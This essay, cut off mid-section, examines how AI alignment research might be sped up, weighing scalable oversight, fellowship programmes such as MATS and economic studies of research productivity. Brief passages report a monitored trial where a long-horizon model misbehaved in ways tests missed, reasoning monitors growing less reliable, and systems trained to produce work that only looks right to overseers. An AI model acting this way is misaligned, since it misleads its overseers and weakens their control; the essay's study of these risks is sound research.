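# Accelerating AI alignment research: which ways of speeding up hard-to-test fields have worked

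## What makes alignment research slow and how its speed can be judged

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when those systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that build the most capable models have alignment teams, as does the British government's AI Security Institute. Some universities and non-profit groups also work on alignment. People in the field usually contrast it with capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems better at tasks.

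Many alignment researchers want their field to move faster, usually for the reason the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Working out how to build a superintelligence safely may take a lot of difficult work, and the people who could do it are few and work slowly. If AI systems start to speed up capabilities research while safety research still depends on human labour, he expects the humans to run out of time unless developers hold capabilities back.

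Alignment research is difficult to speed up because alignment is a hard-to-test field, where wrong answers can stand for years because no quick, trusted test exposes them. Psychology, the study of consciousness, and parts of mathematics and cryptography have the same problem, so their history is a useful guide.

### Overseeing work that people cannot check

A person who asks an AI system for a ten-line program can read the program, run it and see whether it works. Suppose the system rebuilds a bank's software over a weekend, and none of the bank's engineers can follow all of it. They can still rate how good the result looks, but if developers train the system on those ratings, they reward work that looks right to the engineers, even where the engineers are mistaken.

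*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a late 2025 post by an Anthropic researcher, describes this difficulty as a loss of ground truth, meaning a trustworthy record of which outputs were good. As long as a human can read a transcript of what the system did and spot the fault, developers can fix it and try again. They can no longer rely on this when the system is smarter than its overseer. Researchers call the attempt to extend human oversight past this point scalable oversight. In the researcher's view, the problem had not really arrived yet, because people could still review current models' work directly. That view may be going out of date. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that it is becoming increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable AI is.

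### The research cycle

Researchers working on such a problem repeatedly choose a question, define it, run a test or write a proof, interpret the result and hand it to others to check. Some of these steps are much easier to judge than others.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea taken from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Crisp tasks, such as checking a proof, have results that someone can verify and on which experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria of success, so competent experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are harmless because people judge them well, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, even though hardly anyone could write down the criteria. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those that people judge wrongly in a systematic way.

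Suppose a team wants to know whether a weak overseer can train a stronger system. Choosing this question over others is fuzzy, since nobody knows in advance which line of work will succeed. Defining the question is fuzzy too. The team has no superhuman system, so it uses a small language model as the overseer and trains a larger one. Then it picks a score, such as performance gap recovered, which is the share of the gap between the overseer's score and the larger model's best attainable score that the training method closes. Reasonable people disagree about whether a small model overseeing a larger one is a good analogy for a person overseeing a superintelligence.

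The test itself is mostly clear-cut: the code runs or fails, and the score is a number. Interpreting that number is less clear-cut, because the team has to say what closing 70% of a gap between two existing models implies about a system that nobody has built. Other researchers can rerun the code and redo the arithmetic, but they have only their own judgement to assess the team's interpretation.

Even the well-defined middle part of the work requires judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which one AI system probes another for bad behaviour. Somebody has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret each run, even though the work looks like engineering. Those choices affect whether the experiment is later judged valid.

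Carlsmith is more hopeful about how much of the field people can evaluate. He divides research into three kinds: work that people judge by whether a number went up, "normal science" that they judge by experiment or mathematics, and conceptual research, where they fall back on "just thinking about it". He thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating. He worries more about the conceptual part, which he groups with philosophy and futurism. Conceptual progress here means better definitions, questions, arguments or theories, rather than more data or higher scores. One problem with his division is that empirical projects also begin and end with conceptual steps, as in the weak overseer case.

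### Why researchers work with proxies

Capabilities research is fuzzy too, and its researchers also follow hunches, but a bad hunch eventually shows up in a benchmark score. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, explains the difference as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A drug company would learn most directly whether a compound works by giving it to patients, but they may die if it fails. Petri-dish experiments harm nobody, but their results may mislead.

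Capabilities research has a fairly smooth path between those extremes. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can have it trade with a virtual wallet, then with a real one, and then have it try to raise the value of a company. The financial and legal risks grow, but the developer learns something at each step. For alignment, the direct experiment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the system.

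Alignment researchers use proxies for the properties they care about but cannot measure directly. They run honesty tests, deliberately train small models to misbehave so they can study them, and look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. They then have to judge how closely each proxy tracks the property it stands for.

Other sciences have recovered from bad judgements because later work corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which 19th-century physicists supposed light to travel. Physicists gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues write that this kind of correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment it may come too late, since an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a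 company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. They expect errors by AI researchers to escape notice even more easily.

### The case for learning from deployment

OpenAI takes a different view of how much can be learned from real-world use. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company says it expects AI to advance through a series of increasingly useful systems, with no single jump. If so, each system provides evidence about the next, and OpenAI describes its approach as "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". Iterative deployment means releasing systems in steps and strengthening safeguards along the way. The company concedes that safety is harder to measure than skill at mathematics, and that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

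Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post biased OpenAI towards releasing models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

A later episode supports OpenAI's general point. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a limited, monitored trial in which staff used a model built for long autonomous tasks and saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added monitoring. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the rest to be of low severity. This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives no catch rate. The trial worked because staff recognised the failures and could still switch the model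 off.

The two conditions may not both hold for much more capable systems. According to Griffin, the disagreement is over how continuous AI progress will be and how much of the work on present models will carry over to superhuman ones.

OpenAI's position has also shifted. Pachocki still argues that alignment has advanced together with general AI progress. His examples are training on human feedback and monitoring a model's written-out reasoning, which became possible only with models that reason in writing. But he reports that OpenAI can rely on such monitoring less and less, and he hopes for voluntary slowdowns because no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* also supports outside conceptual work, partly as a hedge in case today's dominant methods stop scaling. On the evidence so far,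 deployment is a good test of claims about systems whose behaviour people can still read, but applying its results to systems whose behaviour they can't is extrapolation.

### Work that people can split and work that has to wait

Hiring more people helps only with tasks that people can do at the same time. Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based a 2022 argument on this limit. In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that many people can do side by side. The other 100 come in four 25-year pieces, and adding staff cannot shorten any of them. Enough recruits could finish the 900 person-years in five years, but the whole project would still take 25. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, work that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to finish the 25-year pieces, even if the same work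 completes all 900 of the parallel person-years.

Soares invented the numbers to illustrate the structure of his argument, not as estimates. He expects long sequences because of historical examples. General relativity seems to have needed one person to spend years reworking the concepts, and sometimes a new generation has to grow up with a flawed framework before anyone finds a better one. These examples come from theory, which is among the hardest kinds of work to divide among researchers. Soares acknowledged that observing the behaviour of existing models is easy to divide. How much his argument matters therefore depends on how much of alignment still lacks its basic concepts, which is itself unclear.

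The economist Phil Trammell (2026) discusses the same limit more generally in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but two research teams may do the same work, and a second copy of a paper adds almost nothing. Experiments also take time because some computations must wait for the results of earlier ones. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how tight these limits are. He proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents one well-defined problem for a fixed period, to find when extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

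A formula that computer scientists know as Amdahl's law gives the limit when a tool speeds up only part of a project. Let *p* be the share of the project's time that the tool affects, and *s* the factor by which it speeds up that share. Then:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose coding and experiments take up four months of a ten-month project, and a tool makes them ten times faster. Those four months shrink to 0.4 and the other six don't change, so the project takes 6.4 months. The overall speedup is 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56 times. Even an infinitely fast tool would raise the speedup to only about 1.67 times.

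In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, then at OpenAI, said that to get a lot of work out of AI systems, one would want them to do 99 or 99.9% of the tasks. If 1% of the work stays at human speed, the formula limits the overall speedup to a hundredfold.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) gives as a reason for optimism that his colleagues spend only a very small fraction of their time on decisions of taste, such as which experiment is worth running. If that fraction were 5% and could not be sped up, speeding up everything else could make the research at most twenty times faster. But this calculation assumes that the amount of work is fixed. If ten times as many experiments need ten times as much interpretation, the slow part grows with the output, and work that takes a small part of the week now could later take most of it.

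### Telling whether research went faster

There is no agreed unit of research speed. Griffin notes that different measures of progress cannot be converted into one another, and that what ultimately matters is whether people solve alignment for a given level of AI capability before AI reaches it.

Research progress is often measured by counting papers and citations because anybody can do it, but these counts are poor proxies for conceptual progress. A paper that introduces a definition that reorganises a field counts the same as one that reports a minor variation on a known test. The number of papers rises when researchers split one result into several papers, and it can fall when somebody shows that a popular question was confused and people stop writing about it. Citations measure attention, some of it from critics. In a tally made in 1880, papers on the aether, which physicists later abandoned,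 would have counted the same as any others in physics.

Counting papers also hides the assumptions they share. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI system is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has a 30% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about six in a million, but if the whole risk comes from the shared theory, it is 30%.

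Even with a good measure, evaluators would still need to know what caused a change in it. The counterfactual effect of a programme, grant or tool is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For example, if 60 of a course's 100 participants work in alignment a year later, but 45 of them would have done so anyway, the counterfactual effect is 15 people. Organisers can count the 60 but can only estimate the 45, and the methods for estimating it vary widely in quality.

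The easiest way to judge research speed is to ask people. Leike reports an informal poll in which alignment managers at Anthropic would have given up 10 to 25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If output rises in proportion to headcount, the managers thought the tools raised output by roughly 11 to 33%. That is a modest gain for a team whose research code, by Leike's account, now comes almost entirely from an AI system. The estimate also rests only on the managers' impressions, with no comparison group.

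A randomised trial assigns support by chance. A funder with 200 suitable applicants and 100 places could draw lots for the places and compare the two groups some years later. If the groups differ by more than chance would produce, the funder can attribute the difference to the support, because only luck separated them at the start. The result holds for the sort of people who applied, and in a small field it may be too noisy to use.

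Few funders want to select applicants at random, but most rank them. Evaluators can therefore estimate the effect of support by comparing the later careers of applicants just above and just below the selection cutoff, who should be similar. This near-miss comparison can show what support did for borderline candidates, but it reveals little about its effect on top-ranked ones. It is also misleading if selectors moved their favourites above the cutoff.

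Investigators cannot randomly assign whole disciplines to grow or to lose their journals, so they look for natural experiments, in which an outside event changes conditions for some researchers and not for others, and compare the two groups. For example, a border closure might cut off mathematicians on one side from foreign work while those on the other side carry on as before. Such comparisons can capture effects on entire fields over decades. However, the investigator has to argue from history that the groups would otherwise have developed alike and that the event did not change several other things at once.

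Good experimental design doesn't fix a bad outcome measure. If funders allocate grants by a perfectly run lottery and count the resulting papers, they can learn how many papers the money produced, but they still have to make a fuzzy judgement about whether those papers brought people closer to overseeing systems smarter than themselves.

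## Training and mentoring new researchers

Training more people can speed up a small field. People usually enter alignment through a fellowship, which pairs a newcomer with an experienced researcher for a few months and pays the newcomer's living costs. Weronika Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish such research programmes in 2026. Funders have put at least $70 million into training programmes for AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment. The best-known programmes report that most of their graduates go on to work in the field, but nobody has shown how many would have done so anyway.

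### From application to job

MATS, a non-profit that has run fellowships since late 2021, publishes more about its results than most such programmes. For summer 2026 it received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026). The document is an unsigned analysis of the programme's internal data, so its figures carry less weight than those in a signed report.

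Applicants first describe their background and choose a research area. Language models screen out those who clearly fall below a minimum standard and score the rest on research skills, technical ability and soft skills. About 600 people reach the last stage, where they apply to particular mentors and the mentors rank them. In summer 2026, about 63 people who did not get an offer went onto a waiting list.

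A fellow then spends about three months on a research project, usually in Berkeley or London. For winter 2027, MATS offers fellows $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and, for technical projects, up to $16,000 a month of computing. Mentors differ in how much time they give. Alex Holness-Tofts, a co-founder of the research non-profit Resolution, offers one to two hours of individual meetings a week, which MATS describes as standard. Each fellow also has a research manager, who supports the project without directing the science. MATS reports that about three-quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months.

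By June 2026, MATS (2026) had taken on more than 500 researchers, who had co-written over 200 papers with more than 12,300 citations in total. Of the alumni who finished before 2025, 80% work directly on AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded a safety start-up that is still active.

Other programmes serve different people or cost much less. SPAR takes undergraduates, graduate students and working professionals. ARENA trains research engineers, about 30 at a time, and LASR Labs takes only 12 to 16 people per cohort. AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder.

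### What alumni can report

In a survey MATS published in 2024, 78% of the alumni who replied said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Asked about timing, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

Only 46% of alumni replied. If the question about publications applied to all alumni, the share who would answer "possibly" or "probably" could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on how those who didn't reply would have answered. The 78% also combines the two answers, although someone who ticks "possibly" may think the paper would most likely have appeared anyway.

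A higher response rate would not solve the main problem, which is that alumni cannot know what careers they would have had without MATS. Some were clearly already heading into alignment research. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would otherwise be doing, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said the same with a mentor. About 30% of surveyed alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People keen enough to work unpaid are also the most likely to have found another way into the field, so a high placement rate may partly reflect whom MATS chose.

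A later survey of MATS alumni, reported in an unsigned write-up, drew 123 voluntary responses in the third quarter of 2025. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The last three help with getting hired, and may give a fellow an advantage over an equally good candidate without making anyone a better researcher. According to the write-up, the survey gives an upper bound on the programme's effect, because successful alumni are more likely to respond.

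### An audit and the reply from MATS

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety examined what 17 training programmes, including all five above, had published about their results. None had published data on a comparison group, not even a follow-up of rejected applicants. Any programme that mentioned its counterfactual effect had asked participants to estimate it.

The reporting also left out basic information. Only two of the 17 gave a response rate for the survey behind their figures, and only one gave its full cost per outcome. None had announced which outcomes it would count before a cohort began. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and has raised $35 million, stated that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define those roles or give the number of graduates.

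AI Safety Camp, one of the least-funded programmes, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so those who became much more active afterwards may have done so without it.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp had sought an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while well-funded programmes had less reason to. He added that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field, had investigated MATS in detail several times but never published the results. These investigations may well be good, but outsiders cannot check them and other programmes cannot learn from them.

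Kidd also objected to the audit's standard. He wrote that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, even if some of them would have entered the field anyway. This is a reasonable aim, since a good researcher who starts a year earlier does an extra year of work. But whether MATS achieves it still depends on what would have happened without the program, and evaluators could test this by comparing how long accepted and rejected applicants take to find their first job in the field.

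Several people in the discussion wanted MATS to go further and allocate one round of places by lottery among its best applicants. Kidd gave three reasons against this. He expects human-level AI within a few years, so he thinks every cohort matters and fellows who are even slightly weaker could do harm by wasting top mentors' time. Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS cannot make them accept somebody they don't want. The results would also arrive late, because new organisations, senior appointments and influential papers usually appear 6 to 18 months after the fellowship ends.

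### How a near-miss study would work

The auditor's own proposal, a near-miss comparison, avoids all three objections because it uses decisions the programmes have already made. Every programme in the audit scores its applicants and rejects most of them. An evaluator would list the applicants who scored just above and just below the cutoff in a past round, then look up who was working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision and, as a secondary outcome, who had published by then. Most of this information is on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings, so the study would not depend on survey responses. The programmes would need a legal basis for using old applications in this way, such as fresh consent.

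Small cohorts make this comparison difficult. Suppose 60% of people just above the line work in the field after 18 months, against 45% of those just below. With 20 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 16 percentage points, so a true effect of 15 points would be impossible to distinguish from chance. An 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level requires about 170 people on each side. MATS would have to combine eight or nine cohorts to reach that number, and LASR Labs, with at most 16 fellows at a time, could never reach it alone. The auditor therefore suggests pooling data across programmes, although a pooled study could show that fellowships work on average without showing which ones do.

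MATS also has no single cutoff, because mentors rank their own applicants. The waiting list looks like the best available comparison group, but some people on it will join another fellowship or reapply to MATS and get in. Comparing participants with the waiting list would therefore measure what MATS adds to an applicant's next-best option, which could be small even if mentoring does a lot of good.

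An organiser at ML4Good, another training programme, raised a different objection, that studying borderline applicants reveals nothing about the best participants. He estimated that in a group of 15, the best three often have more impact than the other twelve combined. The auditor answered that the best participants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference to applicants near the cutoff. They could both be right. Studying borderline applicants would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but it could not settle whether the programme should exist.

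The audit has already had a small effect. ML4Good, which was not among the 17, responded by publishing its own impact assessment, with a response rate and a full cost per outcome. It also said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

### When a placement adds a researcher

A placement adds to the field only if the person would not have entered it anyway and the employer would not have filled the post with somebody equally good. Even a perfect near-miss study would test only the first condition. Suppose a programme places 80 people in alignment jobs, and 50 of them would have found such jobs without it. If employers had equally good candidates for 20 of the other 30 posts, the field has gained ten researchers.

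No programme in the audit had published anything on whether its graduates displaced equally good candidates. Finding out would require asking employers, ideally when they hire, who the other finalists were and what the employer would have done if this candidate had not applied. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours came closest, reporting 15 placements in which the employer hired somebody it had not otherwise been considering.

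Displacement matters much less for people who start organisations, because they create posts instead of competing for them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, has said that Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland, of the research group Timaeus, thinks his group's research agenda would probably have existed anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. This evidence comes from two successful alumni, and nobody has counted the organisations founded by rejected applicants. Still, if MATS has a large effect, it is more likely to show up among alumni who start organisations than in the overall placement rate.

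A fellowship can also help employers identify good researchers, even if it adds none to the field. An employer with a mentor's detailed account of a candidate's work over three months can skip much of its own screening.

### How well selectors can pick

The value of that screening depends on how well anyone can predict who will become a good researcher. The selection analysis compared the application data of past MATS fellows with the ratings that their mentors later gave them. In three successive cohorts, everything in the application together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. (The document sums this up as "at most ~25%", which does not match its own middle figure.)

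CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, did worse. Its scores predicted admission fairly well. In a random pair of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher score 70 to 78% of the time. But among those admitted, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings in three cohorts.

These figures probably understate how well selection works, because mentors rate only the people who were admitted, after most of the weak applicants have been screened out. Similarly, height predicts little among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall. The ratings are also only a proxy. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, but the four scores rose and fell together, which suggests that each mentor formed one overall impression and applied it to all four.

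Senior researchers' first impressions do not seem much better. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a forum post from early 2023, an anonymous senior researcher looked back at 60 junior people met before 2021 and rated, on a ten-point scale, how promising each had seemed at first and how promising each seemed now. The average change was only 0.05 points, so the early impressions were not biased in either direction. But the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, and most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher had limited trust in these results because the early ratings were guesses made years later.

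If selection is this noisy, a programme can probably separate strong applicants from weak ones but not the 115th from the 125th. That suits a near-miss study, which needs the applicants just above and just below the cutoff to be alike. It also weakens Kidd's worry about slightly weaker fellows, at least for a lottery confined to the last few places. His worry about delay is stronger. A study of past applicants could start now, but a lottery for 20 places in each of MATS's three yearly cohorts would take almost three years to produce groups of 170, and the outcomes would take another 18 months.

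### Why mentors are scarcer than juniors

Many of the field's employers seem to have enough junior applicants. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations told him that their main constraint was a shortage of senior people to supervise others. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to spend limit their hiring. They hire people who can work alone from the first day, which in practice requires experience. Teichman presents this as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

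Żurek came to a similar view after reviewing about three years of published material. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet the field still gets far more junior researchers than it can easily supervise. She says research managers are particularly hard to find, although they need not be great researchers themselves. They do seem to help mentors get a little more done. In winter 2023–24, the median MATS mentor reported getting 10% more done because of the programme's research managers, and so did the median fellow.

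AI tools may be making the shortage worse. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and produce work that somebody has to redo. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. Most technical organisations still prefer people who can run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, but a majority expected people who can open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. They found research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and know when to drop one, the most essential skill and the hardest to teach.

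All this evidence comes from asking people in the field, and MATS, which raises money to train researchers, collected much of it. But MATS's finding implies that more junior graduates alone would help little, which weakens the simplest case for its work. Public data on how long vacancies stay open, or on why hiring searches fail, would be a better test, but the auditor found none.

### What happened when German mathematics lost its professors

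It is hard to measure how much a good mentor matters, because the most talented students seek out the best mentors and would probably have done well anyway. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) avoids this problem by using a natural experiment, studying what happened to mathematics doctoral students after the Nazi government expelled many of their professors.

In April 1933, two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants. Most professors were civil servants, so the law applied to them. Over 1933 and 1934, German universities lost 41 of their 224 mathematicians, or 18%. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 and Berlin 5 of its 13, while Munich, Marburg and many others lost none. Students at Göttingen therefore saw the quality of their teachers fall sharply for reasons unrelated to the students' own talent. Almost all of the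 expelled professors left the country at once, so they could hardly go on supervising their students.

Waldinger followed 690 people who took doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938. He scored each professor on articles published in top journals from 1925 to 1932, weighted by how often others cited them over the next 50 years, and averaged the scores to measure a department's quality. Because the articles all predate the expulsions, each professor's score stayed fixed, and a department's quality changed only when people left or arrived. Quality rose in some departments because the expelled professors had scored below the average there.

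He then compared how students' outcomes changed in departments that lost professors and in departments that did not. This removes the effects of lasting differences between departments, such as Göttingen and Marburg, and of anything that affected all German students in a given year. Waldinger reports several checks that the two groups of departments had followed similar trends before 1933. He also accounted for the number of students per professor, to separate the effect of having worse teachers from that of having fewer.

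The effects were large compared with the averages for the whole sample. The standard deviation is a common measure of how much departments differ in quality.

| Outcome for the student | Average in the sample | Effect of a department one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
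| Received any citations over a lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These students were already a select group. Only about 8% of mathematics students in Germany went on to a doctorate, and many of the best moved to Göttingen or Berlin to work with a particular professor. The quality of the people around them still greatly affected their careers.

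Some of that difference may come from contacts rather than training. A famous professor can recommend a student for a job, but an exile in New York could do little for a student seeking a post in Leipzig. The MATS alumni who named connections and references among the programme's benefits were describing something similar. The citation results are harder to explain this way, though well-connected authors also get cited more.

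In a companion paper, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the productivity of established professors depended on the quality of their co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked, and not on the quality of the local department. He concluded that the department matters most to young researchers, who do not yet have a professional network outside their own university.

The German doctorates Waldinger studied differ greatly from a fellowship such as MATS. Doctoral students worked on their theses for about three years, while MATS lasts three months, or nine to fifteen months with the extension. Alignment also has no group of mentors whose judgement has held up over decades as well as that of Göttingen's mathematicians. But Waldinger's study is the only evidence here that does not rely on the opinions of participants or employers, and it suggests that a programme that grows by recruiting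 weaker mentors would lose much of the benefit of mentoring.

Growing by assigning more fellows to the same good mentors also has a drawback. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked its mentors what they would give up to take on one more fellow, and 95% said it would slow their own research.

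## What happens to progress when a field grows

Even if every fellowship graduate became a good researcher, a field with twice as many researchers might not progress twice as fast. Newcomers may repeat each other's work, compete for the same posts, or write more papers than their colleagues can read. They may also bring ideas that the field lacked. Most attempts to measure these effects suggest that the rate of progress grows more slowly than the number of researchers, but they all depend on doubtful measures of progress.

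### The idea-production equation

Economists usually describe the output of research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. One way to write it is:

new ideas = *a* × *L*^λ × *A*^φ

Here *L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of existing ideas, and *a* is a constant for overall research productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much output rises when more people work at the same time. The exponent φ (phi) sets how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, past discoveries help, as when a new proof technique opens up other problems. If φ is negative, new discoveries take more work because researchers have already made the easy ones.

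When λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas. When λ is 0.75, they produce 2^0.75, or about 1.68, times as many, so each researcher produces 16% fewer on average. Doubling the number of new ideas would then take about 2.5 times as many researchers, and ten times as many researchers would produce only 5.6 times as many ideas.

Economists call this loss "stepping on toes". Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort. They also warn that the data are poor. Often no available measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than setting λ to zero, which would mean that the number of researchers makes no difference. This probably reflects the difficulty of measuring ideas more than the usefulness of researchers, but it means that 0.75 is not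 an established figure.

### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence that research is getting harder. It divides the growth rate of a technology, or of productivity in the whole economy, by the number of researchers behind it. It estimates that number by calculating how many highly educated workers the research spending could have hired.

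Research effort in the American economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so growth per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the chip industry fell between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on which companies' research they counted. They also found declines in crop research and medicine, and in more than 85% of the firms they examined.

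These trends don't show whether the researchers got in each other's way or the remaining ideas were harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a version of the equation for the growth rate of technology in which the exponent on existing technology is −β, where β equals 1 − φ. For 1930–2015, it gives a β of 3.1 if λ is 1, meaning no crowding, and 2.4 if λ is 0.75, meaning a lot of crowding. With either pair of values, keeping up the same percentage growth after technology doubles takes about nine times as many researchers, so the same history fits both cases. The difference matters because a growing field can reduce crowding by spreading people out but can do little about a shortage of easy discoveries.

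Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that Bloom and colleagues observed only economic growth, not ideas. Regulation or changes in competition could slow growth even if researchers are as inventive as ever. Fort and colleagues therefore followed the patents of American firms from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per dollar of research spending had risen. They found similar increases when they counted only patents that other firms often cited, or only those that broke new ground.

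Fort and colleagues' results are still consistent with diminishing returns within a firm. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% tended to get about 2.6% more patents. By the 2010s it got about 4.8% more, which implies that a firm that doubled its spending would get roughly 40% more patents. They caution that these estimates are not causal and that patents cover only some ideas. Alignment researchers have even less data on their own field, since few of their ideas appear in patents or productivity statistics.

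### When Soviet mathematicians arrived

Jones wrote in 2005 that economists had little reason to believe the standard form of his equation was correct. Borjas and Doran (2012) quote his remark in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. They take a different approach, studying what happened to mathematicians already in the United States when many talented newcomers arrived at once.

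For most of the Soviet period, the government restricted its mathematicians' contact with the West. Officials opened letters from abroad, and nobody could publish outside the country without special permission. As a result, Soviet and American mathematicians specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers on statistics.

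After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% settled in the United States, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (2012). American specialists in integral equations suddenly had many new colleagues and rivals, while statisticians had few. Hardly anyone had expected the collapse, so Americans had not chosen their specialities with it in mind, which made the influx a good natural experiment. Borjas and Doran had publication records for all of mathematics going back some 70 years.

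Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet research became less productive after Soviet émigrés arrived. They were less likely to write an exceptionally successful paper, and the weaker researchers among them more often moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the lost American output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased total output.

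The émigrés' students had more productive careers than other students at the same universities. But students of American advisers in Soviet-dominated subjects did worse, and their losses outweighed these gains.

The constant total is hard to interpret, mainly because universities had a limited number of posts and journals a limited number of pages. If a journal prints 40 papers a year, an influx of brilliant mathematicians can improve those papers but cannot increase their number. The study also compared countries and found that competition for both jobs and journal space reduced output. The total may therefore reflect these limits and reveal little about how many ideas people had. A new way of thinking about an old problem may help a subject a great deal without changing how many papers its journals print. At the time, Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, called the Soviet visits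 "fantastic" because of the fresh ideas they brought.

By contrast, Borjas and Doran describe a 2010 study in which Azoulay, Zivin and Wang found that the co-authors of star scientists became much less productive after the stars died. Borjas and Doran also cite Waldinger's finding that the colleagues star scientists left behind in Germany did not become less productive. The result for co-authors is compatible with the Soviet one, because a leading researcher may help collaborators and crowd out competitors. Azoulay, Zivin and Wang acknowledged that they could not measure everything a star had contributed to the field while alive. A study of co-authors is also a poor guide to whether outsiders with different ideas found it easier to enter the field.

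### When the most-cited papers stop changing

In a large field, a new idea also has to get noticed. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they measured how unequally papers shared the citations and how much the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changed.

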